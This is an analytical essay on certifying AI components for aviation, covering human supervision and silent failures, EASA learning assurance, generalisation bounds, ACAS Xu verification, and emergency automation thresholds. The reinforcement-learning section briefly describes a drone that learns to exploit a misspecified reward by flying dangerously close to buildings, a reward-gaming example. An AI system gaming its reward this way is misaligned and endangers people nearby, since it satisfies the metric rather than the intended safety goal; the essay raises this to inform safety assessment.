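At Level 3A, the supervisor acts after an alert. If λ is the rate of dangerous AI failures, s the share of them that raise no alert, and m the share of the others that the supervisor still misses, the rate of harm is

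λ × [s + (1 − s) × m].

With s = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the supervisor misses 10.9% of failures and the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The supervisor therefore makes the operation about nine times safer, compared with a hundred times if no failures were silent. Better training can't bring the rate below 10⁻⁶, because even a perfect supervisor would miss the 10% of failures that are silent. Reducing s to 0.01 would lower the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

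Ordinary aircraft systems can also fail silently. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its 2024 guidance on safety assessments for large aeroplanes, covers failures that would be catastrophic if nobody received a warning. The combination of such a failure and the loss of its warning must be "extremely improbable", or on the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an AI fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, no more than one in 10,000 of those failures could be silent. An applicant might be able to show that a separate sensor checking the AI meets this limit, but could hardly show it for the AI's own estimate of its confidence.

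Even when every failure raises an alert, the AI and the supervisor may both do badly in the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a similar reason why programs written by separate teams fail together: some inputs are difficult for every team. In the table below, bad weather makes the AI more likely to fail and keeps the supervisor busy with other aircraft.

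| | Good weather (99% of hours) | Bad weather (1% of hours) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI failures per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance that the supervisor misses one | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Harm per hour | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The AI still fails at 10⁻⁵ on average, and the supervisor's chance of missing a failure still averages 1% over all hours. But harm is 25 times as frequent as in the first calculation, because half the failures happen in the weather where the supervisor misses half of them. A company that tested its supervisors by simulating failures at random times would measure the 1% correctly but underestimate how often harm occurs. It has to test them in the conditions where the AI tends to fail.

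### When removing the person would lower the risk

Supervisors can also override an AI that was right. If they do this o times per flight hour, and each needless override has a chance h of causing harm, they add o × h to the rate. Writing M for the total share of failures they miss, the two operations compare as follows:

with a supervisor: λ × M + o × h
without a supervisor: λ

Removing the person therefore lowers the risk if

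λ < o × h / (1 − M).

Suppose a supervisor needlessly overrides the AI once in 100 flight hours, and one such override in 10,000 causes harm. These overrides add 10⁻⁶ harmful events per flight hour. With M = 0.109, as in the silent-failure example, the threshold is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

| AI alone | With the supervisor | Effect of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Almost five times safer |
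| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 10% more dangerous |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Ten times more dangerous |

As the AI improves, needless overrides become the main source of harm, and the supervised failure rate cannot fall below 10⁻⁶. Reaching 10⁻⁹ with the same number of needless overrides would require that fewer than one in ten million of them cause harm. That is implausible if the operator takes over and flies by hand, but less implausible if the override can only make a drone hover. The threshold therefore depends on both how good the AI is and what the override does.

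The FAA already allows designers to suppress alerts in critical phases of flight, such as take-off, if the crew's reaction would be more hazardous than leaving the problem alone.

The formula is hard to apply. A supervisor may also help with an engine fire or a closed airport, so λ has to include every danger that the person would have dealt with, not just the AI's mistakes. Nobody has good estimates of o and h for remote supervisors. Überlingen shows that following a person instead of a machine can be fatal, but one accident is little evidence of how often this happens. If a runtime monitor replaces the person, the second line has to include the monitor's missed failures and needless switches.

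### How certification credits human action

A formal safety assessment would not use the 1% from the first calculation, because regulators do not assign a probability to crew error. Instead, the FAA asks the applicant to verify that the system gives the indication, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the required action in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. If all these conditions are met, the applicant may assume that people will take the action. Otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

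Assuming that a supervisor will intervene can affect a failure's severity class. Suppose an AI malfunction during descent would destroy the aircraft unless someone intervened. If the applicant shows that a person will correct it in time, the malfunction may count as a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵. With nobody to intervene, it is catastrophic, and the limit is 10⁻⁹. Removing the supervisor makes the target 10,000 times stricter. The ban on catastrophic single failures also applies, and the usual development assurance level rises from C to A. Under its initial limits on AI components, EASA might therefore accept the AI only with a supervisor.

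Assuming that the supervisor always succeeds can also hide a large risk. The AI in the weather example fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, just within the limit for a major condition. But if every failure the supervisor missed destroyed the aircraft, the supervised fleet would lose one aircraft every 400,000 hours, about 2,500 times the catastrophic limit. The FAA partly guards against this by telling applicants to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not to use crew action in place of proper system design. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS shows the danger of relying on a wrong assumption about pilots.

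Little evidence supported the response times that applicants assumed. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), traces these times to guidance for test flights. Under that guidance, test pilots were to wait at least one second, to represent recognising a malfunction, and then one to three more before reacting. Applicants apparently took this to mean that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX's certification found no studies to support these times. In FAA experiments with private and other non-airline pilots, some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took substantially longer than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the event.

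A provision of US law quoted by GAMA requires more realistic assumptions for new airliners with 30 or more seats, once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. Applicants will have to base response times on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. In a passage quoted by the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also acknowledged that crews' observed behaviour may differ from what applicants had assumed. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had proposed a structured method for checking such assumptions. In 2024, GAMA sent regulators a further report, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis*, on anticipating crew errors.

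All this work concerns onboard crews, who do not have to wait for an operator to finish with another aircraft. In the queueing example with 20 drones, the mean wait alone was three minutes. An applicant probably could not claim credit for the supervisor in failures that develop within seconds, and would have to assess them as if the system were unsupervised.

### Why testing cannot show 10⁻⁹

If the applicant can't take credit for a human supervisor, it has to show that the system itself is reliable enough. The obvious way is to run the system for a long time and count failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λT is about 3, so T hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T.

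| Rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. After any change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count.

Two papers published in 1993 were among the first to describe this problem in detail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, on average, one unit would run for over a million years before failing, and that the first failure would still take 114 years with 10,000 units under test.

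They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement after each fix. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining fault takes longer to find than the one before because it causes failures less often.

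Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees T hours without a failure should give even odds that the next T hours will also be free of failures. Such an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to another billion.

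Simulation can supply many more test hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which revisits their earlier paper, agrees that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is correct, including the program that checks the outputs. For a camera model, the simulated images must also be realistic. Three billion simulated hours would provide little evidence of reliability if none included the kind of glare that confuses the model.

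Engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent hardware channels to support a figure of 10⁻⁹ without testing for it directly. Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut for separately written programs, because showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system meets the target. The same difficulty arises when an applicant multiplies the failure rates of an AI and its monitor.

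### How much prior evidence can help

Applicants also have evidence from before the test, such as a careful development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. This assumes that all ten systems have been shown to be that reliable, and that the new project resembles the old ones.

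Such evidence is more useful for showing that a program contains no dangerous faults than for showing a particular failure rate. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet that flies 90 million hours has a 91% chance of never experiencing the failure. Engineers who are 91% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can claim the same chance without estimating a rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend distinguishing this "probability of perfection" from a failure rate. But if the engineers are wrong, the fault may cause frequent failures, so the regulator must be ready to ground the fleet after the first one.

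This is probably the best defence of how regulators approve conventional software, but it is hard to apply to a trained model. Nobody expects a model that finds runways in camera images to be right about every image, so its developers have to make an argument about how often it is wrong.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what an assessor can safely conclude from an expert's partial confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's chance of failing when needed is below 10⁻⁵, but can't say how high it might be otherwise. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The assessor can then claim only that the chance of failure is below about 0.01, a thousand times the expert's figure.

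Conservative Bayesian inference, a later development of this approach, adds test results while still assuming the worst about whatever the expert leaves open. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault. The worst assumption for the other 10% is a failure rate just above 10⁻⁹, because testing has most difficulty ruling that out. To become 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹, they need T failure-free hours such that

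0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−10⁻⁹ × T)) = 0.95.

T is then about 750 million hours, or 250 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. The prior evidence reduces the testing by three quarters but still leaves far more than anyone can do before approval.

### Whether a model's failure probability means anything

Aviation regulators deal with the problem for conventional software by not requiring a failure rate. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for the current US rule, classifies both design mistakes and crew mistakes as "errors", which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. The failure rates therefore exclude both a programmer's mistake and a supervisor's wrong override.

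One argument for this treatment is that a program is either correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli agreed, but pointed out that the inputs arrive at random. A program that fails on one rare combination of speed and altitude fails as often as flights produce that combination, so a failure rate makes sense even though nothing in the program is random.

The practical argument is stronger. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the airborne software standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a safety standard used in other industries, recommends statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation demands a very low failure probability and then accepts an insufficient method because nobody can prove that the requirement has been met.

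Littlewood and Strigini found engineers still divided in 2011. Some thought that numbers for design faults wasted resources and encouraged self-deception. Others wanted to keep the existing approach because 10⁻⁹ was impossible to prove. Littlewood and Strigini replied that calling one set of practices safer than another is already a claim about probabilities. Ashmore (2014) took a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability only in some cases, so standards will probably not require it, and developers who merely follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

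In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to measure a trained model's performance and use the results in the safety assessment. If the assessment is quantitative, the measurements should give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of model failure will occur. Applicants should also add a margin for the difference between test performance and performance on new data. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

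Asking for a failure rate is more reasonable for a model than for a conventional program, because models make enough mistakes to count. But a model's error rate is usually measured per image, and the safety assessment needs a rate per hour. Suppose a runway-detection model processes ten images a second and gets one in a thousand wrong, or 36 an hour. Conventional software passes on an error only if three images in a row are wrong. If errors are independent, this happens about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If they come in runs of ten because the same glare stays in view for a second, it happens 3.6 times an hour. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the failure rate differs by a factor of 100,000. An applicant therefore has to measure how errors cluster before using accuracy in a safety assessment.

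A model's failure rate also depends on where and when the aircraft flies. EASA warns that these error estimates are averages, and suggests finding the parts of the operational design domain with the most errors and restricting or protecting operation there. In the weather example, grounding the aircraft in bad weather would reduce its flying hours by 1%. It would make the supervised operation about a hundred times safer, because most of the failures the supervisor misses occur in bad weather. Without a supervisor, the same restriction would only halve the failure rate, to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

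## Evidence that a trained model will behave as intended

The failure rates in a safety assessment have to come from evidence about the model. For an AI component, applicants produce that evidence through learning assurance, which Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* arranges in a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests. The W joins two Vs. Developers collect data, train the model and verify it in the left V, then put the trained model on the aircraft computer and verify it again in the right V.

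| Step | Evidence it yields | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Reviewed requirements and a list of conditions with their ranges | Nobody thought of a condition |
| Data | Separate data sets with known origin, checked labels and measured coverage | Rare combinations are missing |
| Training | Settings, training curves and repeated runs | The model works only on data like its own |
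| Verification of the trained model | Error rates on new data, and results under noise and bad conditions | The test data differ from real flights |
| Implementation | A comparison of the trained model with the flight version | Rounding or timing changes an output |
| Final verification | Tests on the aircraft computer with its sensors, and a check that no earlier step is incomplete | The requirements and the tests share a mistake |

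### Requirements and data

EASA illustrates the process with the Visual Landing System, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean. It finds runways in daylight and clear weather and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot makes every decision, so the system is only Level 1A, but the evidence for a Level 3B landing would start the same way.

The applicant first specifies what the component must do, how accurately, and how it should detect conditions outside its ODD. For the landing system, the ODD conditions include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather and, for the camera, brightness and contrast. Experts then judge whether the list and the ranges are complete, because no test can show that no condition was forgotten.

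The applicant also sets requirements for the data, such as where they may come from and how accurate the labels must be. In Daedalean's project, people marked the four corners of the runway in every image, with several working independently to catch mistakes. The developers divided the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate models, and a test set for the final check. A separate group prepared the test set, which the developers could not access. The split was designed to include runways in the test set that the model had not trained on, because a model might recognise a familiar runway by the buildings next to it and still fail to find a new one.

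Showing that the data cover the whole ODD is harder. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the examples in each. If the landing system's eight conditions each had ten ranges, there would be 100 million cells, and putting ten images in each would take a billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls proving completeness in high-dimensional spaces a significant engineering hurdle.

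For the model's measured performance, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of conditions, which is more manageable than covering every combination of all the conditions. If eight conditions are each divided into ten ranges, their 28 pairs give 2,800 combinations. A test set could cover all of these and still contain no image that combines a low sun, a wet runway and an unusually steep approach.

### What MLEAP found

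EASA relied on the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project to find practical methods for this work. According to EASA, the project's topics were how well models generalise to new data, whether data sets are complete and representative, and whether models are robust.

The MLEAP project's main finding on data was that applicants have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive work and judgement by experts. EASA describes some of the tools from the project's interim report. One compresses each example into two or three numbers and plots them, so that an empty patch may reveal missing data. Another compares the training and test sets example by example. A third measures how complex the examples are, which can show that a complicated part of the ODD has too little data.

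These tools can find gaps in the data, but they cannot show that no gaps remain. A two-dimensional plot of camera images discards nearly all their information, so it may not show that images with glare or a particular runway marking are missing. An authority that asks for proof of completeness will therefore get measurements and expert opinion, which are weaker evidence than a tested requirement. At Level 3B, no person supervises the system, so nobody is there to notice a condition the experts missed.

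Issue 02 only partly incorporates MLEAP's findings. EASA still expected the project to refine the guidance on generalisation bounds and robustness, and to add criteria for when to use each data method.

### Training and testing the model

During training, the applicant records the model's structure, the cost function, the settings and how the error fell. Daedalean's developers also repeated the training on different subsets of the data. If small changes in the data had produced very different models, a good result from one of them would have been weak evidence that the method was sound. The project relied little on the quality of the training software and instead checked the finished model. This is sensible, because a model that passes independent tests is no worse if it was trained with ordinary open-source tools.

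The test set then gives an error rate on images not used in training. EASA also asks for tests of stability and robustness. In the stability tests, small disturbances such as sensor noise should not change the output much. The robustness tests cover conditions such as snow and fog. Testers should also include inputs from outside the ODD and inputs deliberately altered to mislead the model.

A test set can lose its value after one use. If the model fails in haze and the developers add hazy images and retrain it, their knowledge of the test results has influenced the new model. A second test on the same images could then overestimate the model's performance, so the applicant may need a new independent set, which is expensive if the set is large.

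### Moving the model to the aircraft

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers on the ground. To run it on board, they convert it to another format, remove the parts needed only for training and may use less precise arithmetic. These changes can alter the model's decisions. Suppose the model accepts landing sites that score above 0.5. A site that scores 0.5003 on the training computer could score 0.4998 on the aircraft, where the model would reject it.

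EASA therefore asks applicants to define acceptable differences in advance and to compare the two versions, for example by running the same test set on both. Applicants must also show that the aircraft computer always produces the answer in time. Existing guidance for software and hardware covers much of this, but not graphics processors, whose timing is hard to predict.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) covers this step for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. This application is more modest than automatic landing, with the advantage that engineers can compare the model's output with a known weight.

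In the final steps, engineers test the component with its real sensors and the surrounding software. They also review the earlier work to check that the test data covered the operational design domain (ODD) and that every discrepancy has an explanation. EASA calls this review "verification of verification". It can catch a skipped test, but it doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative test set.

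### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A measured error rate is an estimate, because another test set would give a slightly different rate. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error in operation is likely to be from the measured error.

One kind of bound starts from the training error and the flexibility of the model. A very flexible model can memorise its training data, so a low training error is weak evidence about new images. The example in Issue 02 limits the gap to

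√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures flexibility as the largest number of examples that models of this type could label in every possible way. For an illustrative d of 100,000, a million images and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 0.55. A model with no training errors might then be wrong on 55% of new images, which is useless as a guarantee. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take about 1.7 trillion images. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

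Applicants can get a much tighter bound from a separate test set, because the model's flexibility no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that for n independent test images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.001 and a 0.001 chance of drawing a misleading test set, n has to be about 3.5 million images. If the model gets 0.2% of those images wrong, the applicant can claim with 99.9% confidence that its true error rate is below 0.3%. The 99.9% reflects the 0.001 chance of a misleading test set, not the share of images the model gets right.

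Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it requires more test images than necessary when errors are rare. If the images are independent, an exact calculation shows that about 17,000 are enough to establish, with the same confidence, that a model with a measured error rate of 0.1% has a true rate below 0.2%. Applicants can therefore test on fewer images by using a better statistical method.

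Successive video frames are not independent, because the same glare can spoil many in a row. At ten images a second, 3.5 million images would take only 96 hours to record and might come from about 1,900 three-minute approaches, each with 1,800 nearly identical images. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same approach would reduce the collection to the equivalent of roughly 19,000 independent images and widen the margin from 0.001 to about 0.013. If all the approaches were to the same 50 runways, the evidence about unfamiliar runways would be weaker still.

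The bound also depends on the test images coming from the same mix of conditions as real flights. An applicant who tests mostly in southern Europe gets a valid bound for southern Europe, and more images from there will not show how the model performs on a snowy runway in Norway.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

A bound on the error rate that looks strict for one image can be loose for an hour of flight. If the model made no mistakes on 3.5 million independent images, the applicant could claim with 99.9% confidence only that the model gets fewer than about two in a million wrong. At ten images a second, that still allows about one error every 14 hours.

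If every error on an image caused a major failure, the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per image. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 25 billion independent images without an error. For a catastrophic failure, the number of images needed would be 10,000 times larger.

Conventional software can filter out a model's errors on isolated images. In Daedalean's landing system, this software tracks the aircraft's position over time and can reject a sudden jump, so the requirements for the model concern errors over sequences of images.

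The natural unit of evidence is then a complete approach, with its own weather, runway and lighting. The applicant no longer has to show an almost impossibly low error rate per image, but each test takes minutes instead of a tenth of a second. The limits of flight testing therefore apply again. With one approach per flight hour, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour with 95% confidence takes 300,000 approaches without a failure.

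### What formal verification has proved

Testing checks a model only on the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so it could in principle cover the inputs that tests miss. Researchers have studied it most closely on neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which looks up its advice in large precalculated tables. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, these tables are difficult to store on certified aircraft computers, and neural networks can compress them, but with some loss. In an early version of ACAS Xu, 45 networks replaced more than 2 gigabytes of tables with less than 3 megabytes.

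Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Each network has six layers of 50 artificial neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

Each neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, and a program can solve it exactly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) wrote a program called Reluplex that rules out large groups of combinations at once, and used it to check ten properties. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" within a defined range of situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead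 and approaching. It also found an input for which one network broke a rule about which advice may follow a weak left turn. Some of the proofs took more than a day.

Testing could not give the same certainty about those ranges. But each property concerns a single piece of advice, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The result applies to the early networks and not to ACAS Xu in general, but it shows that a network can satisfy many sensible properties and still fail at its task.

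Verification programs have improved greatly since Reluplex. In the annual VNN-COMP competition, the best programs solve the standard ACAS Xu problems within about two minutes each. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle some networks with millions of parameters.

Network size is only part of the difficulty for a camera model. The landing system's images have 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, which gives 786,432 input numbers, compared with five for ACAS Xu. Engineers can write "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" as limits on a few of the ACAS Xu inputs, but nobody has a similar formula for "this image contains a runway". Proofs for camera models therefore usually concern small changes to a single image. A proof might show, for example, that slightly altering the brightness of any pixel will not move the detected runway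 by more than a metre. EASA considers formal methods promising but noted in 2024 that they were limited to such local checks. Each proof covers only one image and slight variations of it, which leaves the rest of the ODD to testing.

A proof also has to apply to the version of the model that runs on the aircraft. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that tiny rounding errors can invalidate a guarantee calculated with exact arithmetic.

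As of August 2026, formal verification had not removed the need for other evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, runtime monitors and limits built into the architecture each met only some of the objectives.

The "safety net" in that title avoids the problem for networks like those of ACAS Xu. Because the original tables contain the correct answer for every stored situation, developers can check the network against every entry and store a correction wherever it differs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes this kind of hybrid as saving memory while keeping the compressed data correct. This may be the strongest evidence available for any trained model in aviation, but it relies on correct answers that engineers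 had already worked out without a trained model, and no table of such answers exists for a model that chooses a landing site from camera images.

### The industry standard and the first projects

EASA sets objectives for what an applicant should show, but leaves most of the methods open. An industry standard is meant to provide an agreed process. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, have been working on it together since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

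EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft standard between 1 August and mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set June 2026 as their publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE also plans to publish a report with supporting information in June 2027, so applicants may at first have to interpret the standard without it.

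Most of the completed work is demonstrations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) reported that machine learning had proved compatible with conventional development assurance only up to DAL C, and only for selected applications. One of these is a system that reads runway signs, which Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) raised from DAL D to DAL C by using two dissimilar networks. This technique is normal for aircraft systems, but Issue 02 rules out reducing assurance levels for items inside an AI component, so EASA might not accept it.

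Daedalean's landing system was also a study, not an approved product. EASA notes that the joint reports did not record all the requirements a real assessment would need. In a separate project, Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne sought FAA approval for PilotEye, a camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilot.

In November 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* stated that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. EASA can assess individual projects under special conditions, but an applicant for Level 3B has no approved system to follow as an example. Even the approval of PilotEye would be of limited help, because its pilot can check the system's output by looking out of the window.

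### Reinforcement learning

Labelled test data suit a model that recognises runways, because a person can mark the correct answer. They are less useful for a model that flies an aircraft, since many control movements can be acceptable and each one changes what happens next. Developers often train flying models by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties based on the results.

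*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 would require applicants to show that the training data, scenarios or stored knowledge are correct, complete and representative, and that the model can handle situations it has never encountered. In reinforcement learning, scenarios largely replace the data set, so an applicant would need good evidence that the simulator behaves like the real world and that its scenarios cover the ODD.

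The reward needs just as much scrutiny. If developers reward a drone for fast deliveries and penalise it only for collisions, it may learn to pass half a metre from buildings. This would earn a perfect score in a simulator without gusts. More flights in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the simulator and the reward.

The industry standard, ED-324, will not settle these questions soon. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of its gaps for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

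### What the assurance ceilings mean for Level 3B

Because of the weaknesses in this evidence, EASA initially allows no items at DAL A or B in an AI component and limits unsupervised learning to DAL D. It attributes the general limit to limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It notes in particular that generalisation bounds are even less mature for unsupervised learning. Without labels, it is harder to say what counts as an error, and so to limit how often errors occur.

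Neither EASA's June announcement nor its September conference paper mentions a change to these ceilings in Proposed Issue 03. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, only under strict criticality limits. Applicants should therefore plan on the ceilings in Issue 02 until EASA announces a change.

The ceilings already restrict systems with a pilot. Daedalean's landing aid only displays information, but EASA estimates that it could contribute to failure conditions as severe as hazardous. A hazardous condition normally requires DAL B, which is above the ceiling. EASA adds that connecting the system to an autopilot would require considering more severe failures.

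An unsupervised landing with passengers is the extreme case. If a wrong output from the model could destroy the aircraft, the function normally requires DAL A, but the model may reach only DAL C. Better test results alone would not close this gap, because the DAL C limit applies whatever error rate the applicant measures. The one-level reduction EASA has proposed for systems with a net safety benefit would not close it either, because it excludes the most catastrophic failure conditions.

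The applicant's best option is to design the aircraft so that the model cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. For example, a trained model could propose landing sites, while conventional software at DAL A accepts only those on a surveyed list and flies the approach. A bad proposal might waste time or fuel, but it could not send the aircraft into a crowd. With enough fuel in reserve, the applicant might be able to argue that the worst effect would be classified as major, which would fit DAL C.

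It is uncertain whether EASA would accept this argument. Although reductions within an AI component are banned, Issue 02 lets the safety analysis assign different levels to different components. An applicant could argue that the conventional software makes the model's failure less severe, so DAL C is the model's proper level rather than a reduction. EASA could answer that the model is still part of a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The applicant would need a ruling early in the project because the whole architecture depends on it.

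This design also works only where conventional software can recognise every dangerous output, which it cannot do when the model chooses between two diversion airports. If the wrong choice could leave the aircraft without a safe place to land, the safety of everyone on board still depends on the model's judgement, so the ceiling rules out using the model for that choice.

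## When acting without a person could be justified

An AI system that nobody can show to be safe may still be safer than doing nothing. If an aircraft's only pilot is unconscious, an automatic landing that fails one time in ten still saves nine out of ten aircraft that would otherwise crash. One argument for Level 3B can be that nobody is able to act, as in this example. Other arguments are that a person would have too little time to act, or that the machine would do better than a person. Only the argument from better performance would justify flying unsupervised every day.

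### A rule for acting in an emergency

An automatic system can't be certain that an emergency is real. A pilot who does not respond may be unconscious or just busy. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, and measure harm on a scale where 1 is the loss of the aircraft and everyone on board:

- h_false is the expected harm of acting when there is no emergency.
- h_none is the expected harm of doing nothing in a real emergency.
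- h_act is the expected harm of acting in a real emergency.

Doing nothing when there is no emergency causes no harm. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when

p × h_act + (1 − p) × h_false < p × h_none,

which rearranges to

p > h_false / (h_false + h_none − h_act).

Suppose h_false is 0.01, h_none is 1 and h_act is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, so the system should act even when the emergency is almost certainly not real. The threshold rises quickly if a false activation is dangerous. In these illustrative cases h_none is always 1:

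| Automatic action | h_false | h_act | Act if p exceeds | False activations per real one at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing that an alert pilot can easily cancel | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.11% | 900 |
| Landing at a good airport | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Landing on a short runway in strong wind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 9 |
| Landing in a field | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

Real emergencies are so rare that even a low threshold for acting requires a good detector. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that were the rate per flight hour, a system that caught every case and landed at a good airport could make 90 unnecessary landings per million hours and still break even. A fleet flying 3 million hours a year would then have three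 real emergencies and 270 unnecessary landings, far more than airlines or passengers would want.

Designers can make the system more likely to act correctly by having it prompt the pilot for a response first. Train drivers have long had to respond to a vigilance device at intervals, and a cockpit could have something similar. A pilot who presses a button within ten seconds has ruled out the emergency with almost no effort. The rule applies when waiting any longer would be dangerous, because until then it is usually worth gathering more evidence.

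The calculation also needs an accurate estimate of p. If a trained model estimates a 5% chance of an emergency when the true chance is 0.5%, the system will land at a good airport when it should have left the pilot in control. Developers can check such estimates against past cases, but those cases will include few real emergencies.

### Nobody able, no time, or a better machine

The argument that a system may act alone because nobody else can is strongest when the person's absence is an accident. If a pilot has collapsed or a drone has lost its link, the only alternative is an aircraft that nobody controls. The argument is much weaker when the manufacturer has chosen to leave the person out. An airliner designed without pilots never has anyone able to act, but it should be compared with the same airliner flown by pilots.

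If someone can act, h_none becomes the expected harm of leaving the emergency to that person. Suppose this is 0.15 because the pilot usually copes. With the other values from the first example, the threshold rises from 1.1% to about 17%. If the pilot would do at least as well as the machine, the machine should not act.

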